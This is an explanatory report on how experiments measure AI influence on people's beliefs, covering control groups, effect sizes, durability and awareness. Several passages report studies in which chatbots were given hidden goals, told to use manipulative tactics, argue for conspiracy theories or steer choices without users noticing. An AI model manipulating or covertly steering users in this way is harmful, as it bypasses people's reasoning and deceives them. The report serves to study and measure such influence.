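# Measuring AI influence on people: belief change, durability, dependence and awareness

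## How an experiment shows that an AI changed someone's mind

AI influence on people is the effect an AI system has on what its users believe, choose and do. Most research on it concerns chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large collections of text and write replies in ordinary language. Psychologists, political scientists and some of the companies that make the chatbots run the experiments, usually online with paid volunteers. Much of their method comes from survey research and the older psychology of persuasion. They use the word "persuadee" for the person whose belief or choice an AI or a human tries to change.

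Suppose a person rates a proposed policy at 45 on a scale from 0 (complete opposition) to 100 (complete support). She then chats for ten minutes with an AI that argues for the policy, and afterwards she rates it at 55. The AI may well have caused the ten-point rise, but two ratings from one person can't establish that, because her rating could have risen for reasons unrelated to what the AI wrote.

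### Why a rating can move by itself

The most ordinary reason is noise. Few people have an exact number in mind for their view of a policy, so they estimate one when a survey asks, and a second estimate often differs from the first. Libby Jenke and Gary King asked the same people identical questions twice within one survey, with unrelated questions in between, and about 23 percent gave a different answer the second time, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Answers also change over longer gaps. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 200 participants answered 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, and two weeks later they gave the same answer only 80 percent of the time. Numerical ratings vary too. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) draws on a retest in Berlin in which people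 twice rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10. A third of them changed their rating by at least two points, which equals 20 points on a 100-point scale, twice the persuadee's ten-point change.

Events between the two ratings can also change people's answers. The Survey of Consumer Finances, a survey of US households, asked the same people in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they would take, and 41 percent changed their choice among the four possible answers. Some of that was noise, but the 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews, and *Same Person, Different Advice* treats part of the change as real. News is less likely to affect ratings taken ten minutes apart than a follow-up survey weeks later.

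Someone who spends ten minutes discussing a topic with an AI also thinks about it, and might have changed their rating as much by thinking alone. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested a related possibility in experiments on conspiracy theories. Participants normally wrote out their evidence for a theory before rating their belief in it, and the writing might itself have exposed gaps in their case. One group therefore rated first and wrote afterwards. Their belief fell by 10.3 points after a chat with the AI, compared with 10.9 points in the usual order, so the order made little difference.

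The experiment included only people who rated their belief at 50 or above, which created a subtler problem. Any group chosen for high scores includes some people who happened to score high that day, and they tend to score lower the next time, whatever happens in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Finally, asking people the same question twice can change the measured effect. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, reran six published survey experiments on three samples of Americans, 13,163 people in all. In each experiment, some people gave two ratings and others gave one. The measured effect was smaller with two ratings in 16 of the 18 comparisons. For example, when the researchers told people that foreign aid takes up about 1 percent of the federal budget, support for aid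 in one sample rose by 11.1 points out of 100 among people who rated it only afterwards and by 6.8 among those who had also rated it before. A person who remembers her first answer may want to stay consistent with it. She may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect.

### Random assignment and the control group

Researchers handle most of these problems together through random assignment, which lets chance decide who hears the AI's arguments and who doesn't. A computer randomly places each volunteer in either the treatment group, which talks with the persuading AI, or the control group, which does something else, often a chat on a neutral topic. Because placement doesn't depend on anything about the volunteers, the groups are similar on average in age, politics, mood and even traits that nobody thought to measure. *Toward Meaningful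 Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), for instance, divided 1,500 people into three groups whose average attitudes before the experiment were 51.3, 49.6 and 49.3 out of 100, differences that chance alone could easily produce.

Random assignment means that noise, news and regression to the mean affect both groups about equally, so subtracting the control group's change from the AI group's largely cancels them. Suppose each group has 500 people and starts with an average score of 45. The AI group ends at 55 and the control group at 47. Two of the AI group's ten points would have come anyway, and the other eight are the treatment effect, which is the average difference between people randomly assigned to the AI's influence and people randomly assigned to something else.

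The reasoning fits in one line of algebra. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, set out a notation that reduces, for a single treatment, to

Yᵢ = πᵢ + dᵢτᵢ

Here Yᵢ is the final rating of person i, πᵢ is the rating she would have given without the AI, dᵢ is 1 if she is in the AI group and 0 if she is in the control group, and τᵢ is the AI's effect on her. The AI group's average rating is the average of π plus the average of τ, and the control group's is the average of π alone. Random assignment makes the two averages of π equal, apart from chance, so subtracting the control group's average rating from the AI group's leaves the average of τ.

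Costello and colleagues tested whether an AI could change the minds of people who believed a conspiracy theory. Belief fell 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9, among those who discussed the theory with an AI that argued against it. It fell 1.4 points in a control group that chatted with an AI about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system, so regression to the mean explains very little of the 14.6-point drop.

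Subtracting the control group's change does not remove every other influence on the result. A control group that chats about cats has no reason to think about the policy, so the treatment effect includes any rethinking that the AI conversation prompts. Researchers who want to exclude it need a different comparison group. People's wish to stay consistent with their first rating also still affects the result. It acts on both groups but mainly holds back people whom the AI would otherwise have moved, so asking for a first rating shrinks the difference between the groups.

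Researchers could avoid that by asking only at the end, since random assignment makes the two groups' final averages comparable without a first rating. Most who study AI persuasion ask twice anyway, because people start with very different views and a first rating lets researchers adjust for those differences. In earlier work, Scott Clifford and colleagues estimated that detecting a small effect reliably takes about 1,000 people if researchers ask once and 200 to 600 if they ask twice. Jordan and colleagues, who measured how much asking twice shrinks effects, still recommend it in most cases.

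In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100. Software then matched each person at random with an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that chatted about something non-political. After the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, they rated their agreement again. The researchers estimated the effect of each kind of persuader with a statistical model that compares people who gave the same first rating.

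### How large the effect is, and how certain

Researchers often call one step on a scale from 0 to 100 a percentage point. A move from 45 to 55 is a rise of ten percentage points, or 22 percent of the starting value. An average rise of ten points does not mean that ten percent of people changed their minds.

Points are hard to compare across studies that use different scales, so many researchers also report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around their average. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the standard deviation was about 25 points for attitudes on a 0–100 scale. With that spread, the imaginary eight-point effect is 8 ÷ 25, or 0.32 standard deviations.

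An effect measured in standard deviations depends on how much participants' scores varied, so anyone comparing two such effects has to look at who took part. Costello and colleagues report an effect of 0.88 standard deviations, nearly three times 0.32. Their groups differed by about 13 points, and the standard deviation before the chat was only about 15 points because everyone in the study had started in the upper half of the scale. In a general sample with a standard deviation of 25 points, the same 13-point difference would be an effect of about half a standard deviation.

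By chance, one group may still have slightly more people who are easily persuaded. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true average effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the experiment. In the imaginary experiment with 500 people per group, if individual changes have a standard deviation of 18 points, the interval around the eight-point effect runs from 5.8 to 10.2. With 50 people per group, it would run from 0.9 to 15.1, so the estimate would be much less precise.

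Hackenburg and colleagues coached elite competitive debaters with a tool that let them study the AI that had beaten them. The debaters became 1.0 point more persuasive, with an interval from −0.5 to +2.5. Because the interval includes zero, the result is compatible with coaching that did nothing and with coaching that helped a little. Some researchers, including Costello and colleagues, instead report a credible interval, which is a range that contains the true effect with a probability of 95 percent, given the data and the assumptions of their statistical model.

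### An average over a group

Liu and Zhang write the AI's effect on each person as τᵢ. Nobody can observe this effect, because a person either talks with the AI or does not, and the rating she would have given in the other case is unknown. An experiment can therefore show that an AI moved a group by eight points on average without showing whether it moved a woman whose rating went from 45 to 55. Everyone may have moved by eight points, or one person in ten may have moved by eighty and the rest not at all. The average could also include people whom the AI moved in the opposite direction.

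In the conspiracy experiment, 75 of the 324 people who started above the midpoint of the scale and argued with the AI ended below it, compared with 3 of 197 (1.5 percent) in the control group. At the control group's rate, about five of the 75 would have crossed the midpoint without the AI's arguments, but there is no way to tell which five. Some of the other 249 also moved a long way down the scale without crossing the midpoint.

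Researchers can also estimate the effect for narrower groups. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and estimated an effect of 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust in AI, and a larger one among people who trusted it more. These estimates help researchers judge who is generally more open to influence, but each is still an average over a smaller group.

### What the rating stands for

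A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that a government hid a crash. An attitude is being for or against something. Confidence is how sure she is, and behaviour is what she does. Researchers often use "belief change" for a treatment effect on either beliefs or attitudes, as this report does. Participants in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* rated their attitude and confidence on separate scales, so a person could place herself at 50 and be very sure of it. Costello and colleagues put belief and confidence on one slider, from "definitely false" through "uncertain" to "definitely true", so 50 can only mean uncertainty.

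A change in what people say may not change what they do. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and measured beliefs and actions separately. In the health experiments, people chose between two food supplements. An AI explicitly instructed to use manipulative tactics reversed more people's preference than a set of printed arguments did. Yet the researchers found no significant difference in how many people gave up part of their payment for a trial of the supplement, or asked to consult an adviser about it. Hackenburg and colleagues did find an effect on action in a fundraising test, where people who had talked with an AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of a £1 bonus to charity than the control group did.

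The rating also doesn't show how the AI changed someone's mind. Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any attempt to change what someone believes or does, and manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. A belief-change score cannot show whether persuasion was manipulative. In their policy experiments, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3 percent of the AI's replies when its instructions called for them and in 8.8 percent when they did not, yet the two versions changed people's beliefs about equally.

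### Moved, lasted, leaned on, noticed

A rating taken minutes after a chat with an AI measures whether the person's belief moved. Researchers also ask whether the change lasted, whether the person has come to depend on the system, and whether they noticed the influence. These outcomes can differ within a single study. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues were able to follow up, the AI moved attitudes by 12.9 points immediately, but only 1.9 points remained when the researchers asked again, typically ten months later. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Spotting falsehoods is only part of noticing influence, but people who miss them have less evidence that someone is steering them.

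A single 14-minute conversation gives people little chance to become dependent on a chatbot, so measuring dependence requires a longer experiment. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Before and after, they reported whether they would choose to talk with an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk with a human. Over such a month, someone could start turning to the chatbot first with personal problems without changing their mind about any policy.

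## Measuring belief change

The eight-point effect in the imaginary experiment would have been different if the researchers had worded the question another way, compared the AI group with different people, or summarised the same ratings with another formula. Published studies differ on all of these choices, so two studies can report very different effects for equally persuasive conversations.

### The question and the scale

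The simplest way to measure belief change is to ask yes-or-no questions before and after people encounter arguments. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) asked 200 people in Hebrew about five contested policies, such as a tax on food high in saturated fat. Each person then either discussed the policies on the messaging app Telegram or read short paragraphs about them, with a human or a GPT-4 chatbot as the partner or writer, and answered again. People changed between 18.4 and 23.6 percent of their answers, depending on the group. The researchers called these shares significant because the confidence intervals excluded zero, but a share of changed answers can't be negative, and inconsistent answers alone would raise it above zero. Jenke and King found about as much inconsistency when nobody had tried to persuade anyone. Havin and Kleinman had no group that answered twice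 without encountering arguments, so their shares mix persuasion with inconsistency. Their better evidence of influence is that people changed their answers more often when their partner had started out disagreeing with them, especially in live conversations.

A yes-or-no question doesn't measure how much a belief changed. On a 100-point scale of support, someone who rises from 55 to 95 would answer yes both times, while someone who drifts from 49 to 51 would switch from no to yes. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) used a slider from 0 to 100 because it registers small shifts that a scale with five or seven options would miss. A slider also leaves more people room to report stronger agreement later. On a short scale, many people pick the top option at the start and can't go higher.

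The wording of the statement people rate matters as much as the scale. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask a chatbot an everyday question. In some groups, the chatbot had a hidden incentive to push them one way. Someone who asked whether to start investing then rated a broader statement, that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. Differences between the statements accounted for 23 percent of the variation in people's starting ratings. The researchers acknowledge that people may read the same statement differently, so a ten-point move on one statement may not equal a ten-point move on another.

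Asking several questions about the same issue reduces the effect of one badly worded question. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three 0–100 ratings for each policy stance. If the random errors in the three answers are independent and each has a standard deviation of 12 points, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 12 ÷ √3, or about 7. In practice, a person's errors on similar questions probably resemble each other, which makes the reduction in error smaller.

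Some researchers also ask people how confident they are. Havin and Kleinman used a scale from 1 to 10 and found that confidence rose in most groups. It rose about as much for answers people kept as for answers they changed. A conversation may therefore make people more confident in views they already held, although without a control group, the rise could also come from answering the same question twice.

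Researchers must also decide which direction counts as success. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had the AI argue for a statement when the persuadee's first rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise. They then reversed the sign of the change for people whom the AI argued down, so that a fall from 80 to 65 scores +15. Without this step, successes in opposite directions would cancel out. But this rule also makes regression to the mean look like movement toward the AI, and only a control group scored the same way can show how much of the movement it explains. For part of their analysis, Shen and colleagues used the absolute size of each person's change, which counts every fluctuation as belief change. It averaged about 16 points even though the median change was close to zero.

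### The before-and-after model

Most large experiments estimate the treatment effect with a regression, a formula that predicts each person's second rating from the first rating and the assigned group. Hackenburg and colleagues registered theirs in advance:

second rating = β₀ + β₁ × first rating + issue + group + β₂ × earlier conversations + persuader + persuadee + error

The group term estimates how many more points, on average, the AI moved people than the control conversation did. It is zero for the control group. The rest of the formula makes this estimate fairer or more precise.

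The coefficient β₁ measures how much of the difference between people's first ratings carries over to their second. If it is 0.9, two people who start 20 points apart would end 18 points apart without any persuasion, which is regression to the mean. Subtracting the first rating from the second would fix β₁ at 1 and ignore this regression. The issue term is included because some of the ten policy stances attract more agreement than others. People could take part several times, on a different issue each time within a study, so the model also includes the number of earlier conversations to account for any effect of practice or fatigue.

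The persuader and persuadee terms allow each person's results to be somewhat above or below average. Nineteen professional canvassers held 975 conversations, about 51 each. These conversations provide much more evidence about those 19 people than about canvassers in general. A model without the persuader term would treat them as 975 independent pieces of evidence and produce an interval that is too narrow.

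With this model, the researchers estimated these immediate effects on attitudes:

| Human persuaders | Effect against a neutral chat, in points (95% interval) | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 |
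| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 |

The AI's effect was about 13 to 14 points, depending on which studies the researchers pooled. They also estimated a separate effect for each lay persuader and debater, and the largest of these 318 estimates was 9.9 points.

Much of the lead came from speed and length. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The 13 points therefore apply to an AI that can send long messages without delay, and an AI that writes like a person in a chat window would score lower.

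### What the control group does

The neutral chat that Hackenburg and colleagues used is an active control, meaning it gives people a similar experience without the persuasion. Moore and colleagues also used one. Their control group rated a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid" but talked with the AI about something else, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Comparing against an active control excludes the effects of simply spending ten minutes with a chatbot, including tiredness and any goodwill toward the researchers that the chat creates.

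The right comparison depends on the question. In the imaginary experiment, the AI raised support by 10 points, and subtracting the neutral chat's 2 points left an effect of 8. If reading a one-sided leaflet raised support by 6 points, the effect compared with the leaflet would be 4 points, which is what the conversation added to arguments that a campaign could have printed. A government worried about AI propaganda replacing ordinary propaganda would want the 4-point figure, while a company that wants to know how strongly its chatbot can move users would want the 8-point one. Someone who saw only the two figures might think they described different AIs, one twice as persuasive as the other.

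### Four headlines from one set of ratings

Researchers can also summarise the same ratings in several ways. The table shows eight invented people. Four talked with an AI that argued for the policy, and four others with the same starting ratings had a neutral chat. "Room covered" is the share of the distance to 100 that a person moved, or (after − before) ÷ (100 − before).

| Before | After the AI | Room covered | After the neutral chat | Room covered |
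|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | 21% | 32 | 3% |
| 45 | 55 | 18% | 47 | 4% |
| 60 | 70 | 25% | 62 | 5% |
| 90 | 95 | 50% | 92 | 20% |

The AI group rose by 10 points on average and the control group by 2, so the treatment effect is 8 points. A press release could also claim, with correct arithmetic, that the AI persuaded half of the policy's opponents to support it, that it strengthened every supporter's view, or that it moved people 29 percent of the way to full agreement.

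The claim about supporters is the most misleading. Both supporters in the control group, which chatted about pets, also rose by two points each, so by this measure the AI had no more effect than the control chat. Unless researchers set a minimum size, even a tiny increase counts as strengthening.

The claim about opponents holds up against the control group, where nobody crossed the midpoint. But the person who moved furthest, from 30 to 45, doesn't count as a flip. The person who flipped moved only ten points, and if she had started at 39, the same change would have left her at 49, still an opponent. A flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many opponents start close to 50. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48 percent of initial opponents who talked with the AI ended up supporting the stance, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders. The gap between AI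 and humans is meaningful because all the persuaders argued the same ten issues with people drawn from the same pool. But the 48 percent would probably be lower on an issue where most opponents start near 10.

The 29 percent is the average of the four shares, and the person who moved least, from 90 to 95, has the largest share. Without her, the average drops to 22 percent. The control group moved 8 percent of the way to the top of the scale, so the AI's contribution is about 21 percentage points. The formula also gives extreme values near the top of the scale, where a person who slips from 98 to 90 scores minus 400 percent.

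The index addresses a real problem, since people who already agree can't move far. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of first ratings and 3.7 among those at the 75th, and they suggest that a lack of room to move may explain part of the gap. The 8-point average in the invented data hides the same pattern, as the gain over the control group shrinks from 13 points at the bottom of the scale to 3 at the top. That average is still the safest of the four figures to use as the headline, because it uses everyone's movement and subtracts the control group's. Reporting the effect at different starting points alongside it gives readers most of what the proportional index offers.

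### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues used flips and strengthening as their main measures of belief. Participants first rated a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. Two groups exchanged at least five messages each way with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. Its instructions called for specific manipulative tactics in one group and forbade deception and invented facts in the other. The control group turned over cards with short arguments that all favoured one side.

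Each person counted toward only one of the two belief measures. People whose first rating opposed the AI's goal could flip if their rating crossed 50, however small the change. People who began neutral or already leaned toward the goal could strengthen, which in the detailed definition meant covering at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. In the invented data, the move from 90 to 95 would therefore count as strengthening, but the move from 60 to 70 would not, although it is twice as large.

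The researchers then tested whether people would act. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and give up part of their bonus for a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see an adviser and stake an extra payment on the investment strategy they had chosen. In the health experiments, they were offered an adviser and a supplement trial. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, which participants learned afterwards.

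The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. In the finance experiments, the AI that used manipulative tactics flipped 327 people and failed to flip 175, for odds of 1.87. The cards flipped 153 and failed to flip 282, for odds of 0.54. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. The AI flipped 65 percent of people and the cards flipped 35 percent, so the ratio doesn't mean the AI flipped 3.44 times as many people.

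| Odds ratio against the cards (manipulative instructions / no manipulative instructions) | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Flipped belief | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Petition or adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In the policy experiments, both versions of the AI had a larger effect than the cards on both belief measures and on petitions, but the difference in donations could be chance. In finance, both versions changed more beliefs than the cards did and got more people to stake their extra payment, but the difference in requests for an adviser could be chance. In health, the AI with manipulative instructions flipped more people than the cards did, but the AI without those instructions strengthened fewer people's preferences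 than the cards did.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. This ranking is based on odds ratios that compare the AI with the cards used in the study, so it depends on how well those cards worked in each domain. With manipulative instructions, the AI flipped 55 percent of the people it could have flipped in health and about 49 percent in policy, but its odds ratio was lower in health because the cards flipped 46 percent there, compared with 31 percent in policy. The odds ratio for strengthening in finance was large, largely because the cards strengthened only 17 percent of people there, compared with 58 percent in health. The researchers note that the cards worked unusually well in health, perhaps because they presented the arguments as reviews by other users. They also found that people rated the AI as less knowledgeable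 and more repetitive in health.

Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure. In the policy and health experiments, those in India strengthened their beliefs less often but committed to actions more often. However, this analysis combined the AI groups with the people who only read cards. The differences could therefore reflect how readily people in each country use the ends of a scale or agree to sign something, as well as how strongly an AI influences them.

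The researchers also tested whether frequent manipulation predicts success. In policy conversations, the more manipulative version of the AI changed beliefs no more than the other. The two versions differed significantly only on belief strengthening in finance and on both belief measures in health. A second AI labelled each message in the policy conversations for eight tactics. People were slightly less likely to move in the AI's direction if it appealed to fear or guilt, and slightly more likely to if it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations can't show that a tactic worked or backfired, since an AI might appeal to fear more often with people who are already resisting. The labels also contain errors. The labelling AI agreed with experts on 95 percent of clear cases but with ordinary raters on only 57 percent of a deliberately difficult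 set.

Shen and colleagues found the same gap in a different way. They ran four existing methods for spotting manipulative language over their 1,035 conversations and compared the output with how much people's ratings had changed. Almost every correlation was close to zero. The exception was a general rating of how persuasive the AI had been, at 0.14. A developer who only counts manipulative messages will learn how often a model manipulates people but very little about how far their beliefs move.

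### Ratings during the conversation

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation don't show when a belief changed. Moore and colleagues asked people for a new 0–100 rating after every message from GPT-5, which usually sent four. They then used a clustering algorithm to group 84 people by how similar their sequences of ratings were. In one group of 44, ratings hardly changed, with an average final shift of 0.04 on the paper's normalised scale. The other 40 people had an average final shift of 0.44. Their ratings moved early, then drifted part of the way back before the conversation ended.

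Few of the 84 people moved by the moderate amount that an average would suggest. But the algorithm sorts people into groups even when there are no sharp boundaries between them, and with so few people the two groups may be the ends of a continuous range. Repeated ratings also interrupt the conversation and keep reminding people of their earlier answers. Since one earlier rating already tends to shrink the measured effect, four more might shrink it further. A comparison with people who give ratings only before and after the conversation would show how much.

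### Simulated persuadees

Recruiting human participants is slow and expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to play the person being persuaded. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) describes the accuracy of these stand-ins as contested, because they can reproduce the spread of answers in large demographic groups but misrepresent particular subgroups and topics.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested six models against 391 people in Britain who had read Reddit comments on three topics and then updated their views. Each model simulated each person using their demographic details and personality scores. When the researchers supplied the person's real starting view, five of the six models showed no systematic lean in one direction. When the models also had to generate the starting view, all six chose neutral positions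 too often, changed their views more often than people did but by smaller amounts, and could not identify which comments people had found convincing.

Predicting how far a given person will move is harder than predicting the average change. Shen and colleagues gave four models the full conversation and the person's first rating and asked them to predict the second. The correlations between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, and the root-mean-square error was 20 to 22 points. People's actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so guessing the average change for everyone would have produced errors of about the same size. Adding demographic details and personality scores did not consistently improve the predictions.

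Using simulated people can also change how the persuading AI behaves. Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini talk with language models playing the participants. When instructed to use manipulative tactics, Gemini used them in 64.5 percent of its messages, more than twice the share in conversations with real people. The researchers think this is probably because the simulated participants conversed differently.

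Moore and colleagues tried to build a better stand-in for a human persuadee. It keeps track of a small network of linked beliefs, such as that short videos harm attention and that social media makes people stupid, each with a probability. When the persuader sends a message, a language model splits it into separate claims, and the program treats each claim as evidence for or against the related beliefs and updates their probabilities. The language model then writes a reply that fits the updated probabilities. Another AI rated how human the resulting conversations and belief ratings looked, from 0 to 100. The network version scored 81, real people scored 80, and an ordinary language model told to play a persuadee scored 65. Looking human to an AI judge is weaker evidence of realism than predicting what particular people will do. The choice of stand-in also affected how skilled the persuader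 appeared. In a test with a naive persuader, the ordinary language model moved toward the persuader's position by 0.08 and the network version moved away from it by 0.07, so a developer could call the same persuader effective or counterproductive depending on the simulation.

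## Whether a changed answer is a changed belief

In the imaginary experiment, the AI group's ratings rose eight points more than the control group's. The AI caused that difference, but people can move a slider without changing what they believe. They may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, wanted to please a courteous chatbot, answered carelessly, or still had the AI's arguments fresh in mind. Comparing them with the control group does little to remove most of these influences. For example, a neutral chat gives people no hint of the answer the researchers want, so if people in the AI group raise their ratings to be helpful, those extra points count toward the treatment effect.

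### Guessing what the researchers want

Someone who rates a policy, reads an AI's case for it and then rates it again can probably tell what the experiment is about, so researchers often hide the purpose. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested whether appeals to people's values would shift their views on public spending, and avoided drawing attention to the appeals. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) used a cover story that invited people to contribute diverse political opinions for AI training. A chatbot game then assigned them a side to argue.

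A cover story only works if participants believe it, so researchers have to ask whether they did. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a chatbot steered people toward a particular book. About 61 percent of them later guessed that it had been steering them, and 96 percent of those also knew the direction. Most participants therefore knew enough to deliberately give the researchers the result they wanted.

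Telling people the purpose outright is a stricter test. If people raise their ratings to please the researchers, those who know which answer the researchers want should raise them most. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* showed one group a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue, its method and the order to hide its goal. The card made the chatbot less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a warning before the conversation cut the AI's effect by about 46 percent across two studies with 3,208 people.

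Participants' wish to please the researchers can't easily explain either result. But people who are warned about persuasion may suppose that the researchers want them to resist it, so some of the fall could be a demand effect in the other direction.

Studies that compare AI with human persuaders face a narrower version of the problem, because participants may want one side to win. In their study of debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people whether their partner was a person or an AI, but many could probably guess from the length and speed of the AI's replies. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, people rated it 7.5 points more human-like.

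### Courtesy, carelessness and fresh arguments

People often soften a disagreement with someone who has been pleasant to them, and they may do the same with a chatbot. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with a partner who argued for an assigned answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, even though every question had an objectively correct answer. Flattery may make people trust an argument more, or make them reluctant to reject it in front of the partner.

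Other evidence is harder to explain as courtesy. Hackenburg and colleagues found that after the slower, shorter conversations, people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by almost 12 points, while their enjoyment and their sense that the AI understood them fell by between 6 and 7. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. If people were mainly being polite, the number of claims should have mattered less than how pleasant the conversation was. But 13 averages are few, and someone who has run out of replies to a long list of claims may also concede a few points out of courtesy.

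One way to check whether people changed their answers out of politeness is to look at what they tell someone other than the chatbot. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it, and also had them write mock social media posts. Average belief moved substantially in both directions. The posts improved considerably when the AI argued against the theory. When it argued for the theory, people's belief ratings rose and they rated the AI as more informative and collaborative than the other group did, but their posts barely changed. Politeness would produce that pattern, but so would a sincere new belief that people are embarrassed to share.

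Carelessness is the easiest explanation to test, and AI studies routinely do so. Jones and colleagues hid three very easy questions among the difficult ones and, in their first experiment, excluded the 14 of 140 people who got at least one wrong. They also excluded two who averaged less than five seconds per answer. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each person was engaging with the conversation. Careless participants usually pull the treatment effect toward zero, because an AI can't persuade someone who isn't reading. They would inflate it only if they skimmed the chat and clicked the answer the AI seemed to favour, and an easy question about something else might not catch them.

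In the last explanation, the changed answer is honest but may not last. Someone who has just read three dozen claims in favour of a policy will have them in mind when she moves the slider, but a week later her usual reasons for doubting the policy may come back to her. The best test is a survey that looks unrelated, sent weeks later, apparently by another organisation, with the policy question among dozens of others. Nothing in it would remind her of the AI's arguments, and she would have no reason to try to please the earlier researchers.

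Follow-ups in AI research are usually less disguised. Hackenburg and colleagues invited the same people back and asked the same three questions about each issue, so anyone who remembered the conversation could have linked it to the follow-up. They argue that inattention or a wish to please can't easily explain an effect that is still detectable after several months, although most of the effect had gone by then.

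### Money and signatures

People can easily move a slider to please someone, but giving up money or signing a petition takes more commitment, so a change in what people do is better evidence that a conversation affected them. Until recently, AI researchers seldom looked for changes in behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier evidence as almost entirely about attitudes. Akbulut and colleagues did include spending decisions in their manipulation study, where the effects on beliefs often differed from the effects on spending.

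The fullest comparison between AI and human persuaders on a real decision is the donation experiment in the study of debaters and canvassers. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and paid 18 of its canvassers £140 an hour, with prizes for the best results. Software randomly assigned 2,888 people to a canvasser, to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, or to a control chat on a non-political topic. The researchers instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. The persuasive conversations typically lasted ten minutes. Each person then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

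Claude's gain over the control group was 21.3 percentage points (interval 16.6 to 26.0), about three times the canvassers' gain of 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6). One point is one penny per person. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated 12.9 points more of the bonus. The canvassers had to type their appeals live and couldn't paste in prepared text, so the result is weak evidence of how Claude would compare with canvassers working in person.

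Carelessness can't easily explain a result like this, because careless people have no particular reason to give more after talking with Claude. Politeness is harder to rule out, because the researchers provided the pound and could see how people used it. A participant could please them by giving up less than £1 of money she hadn't had an hour earlier.

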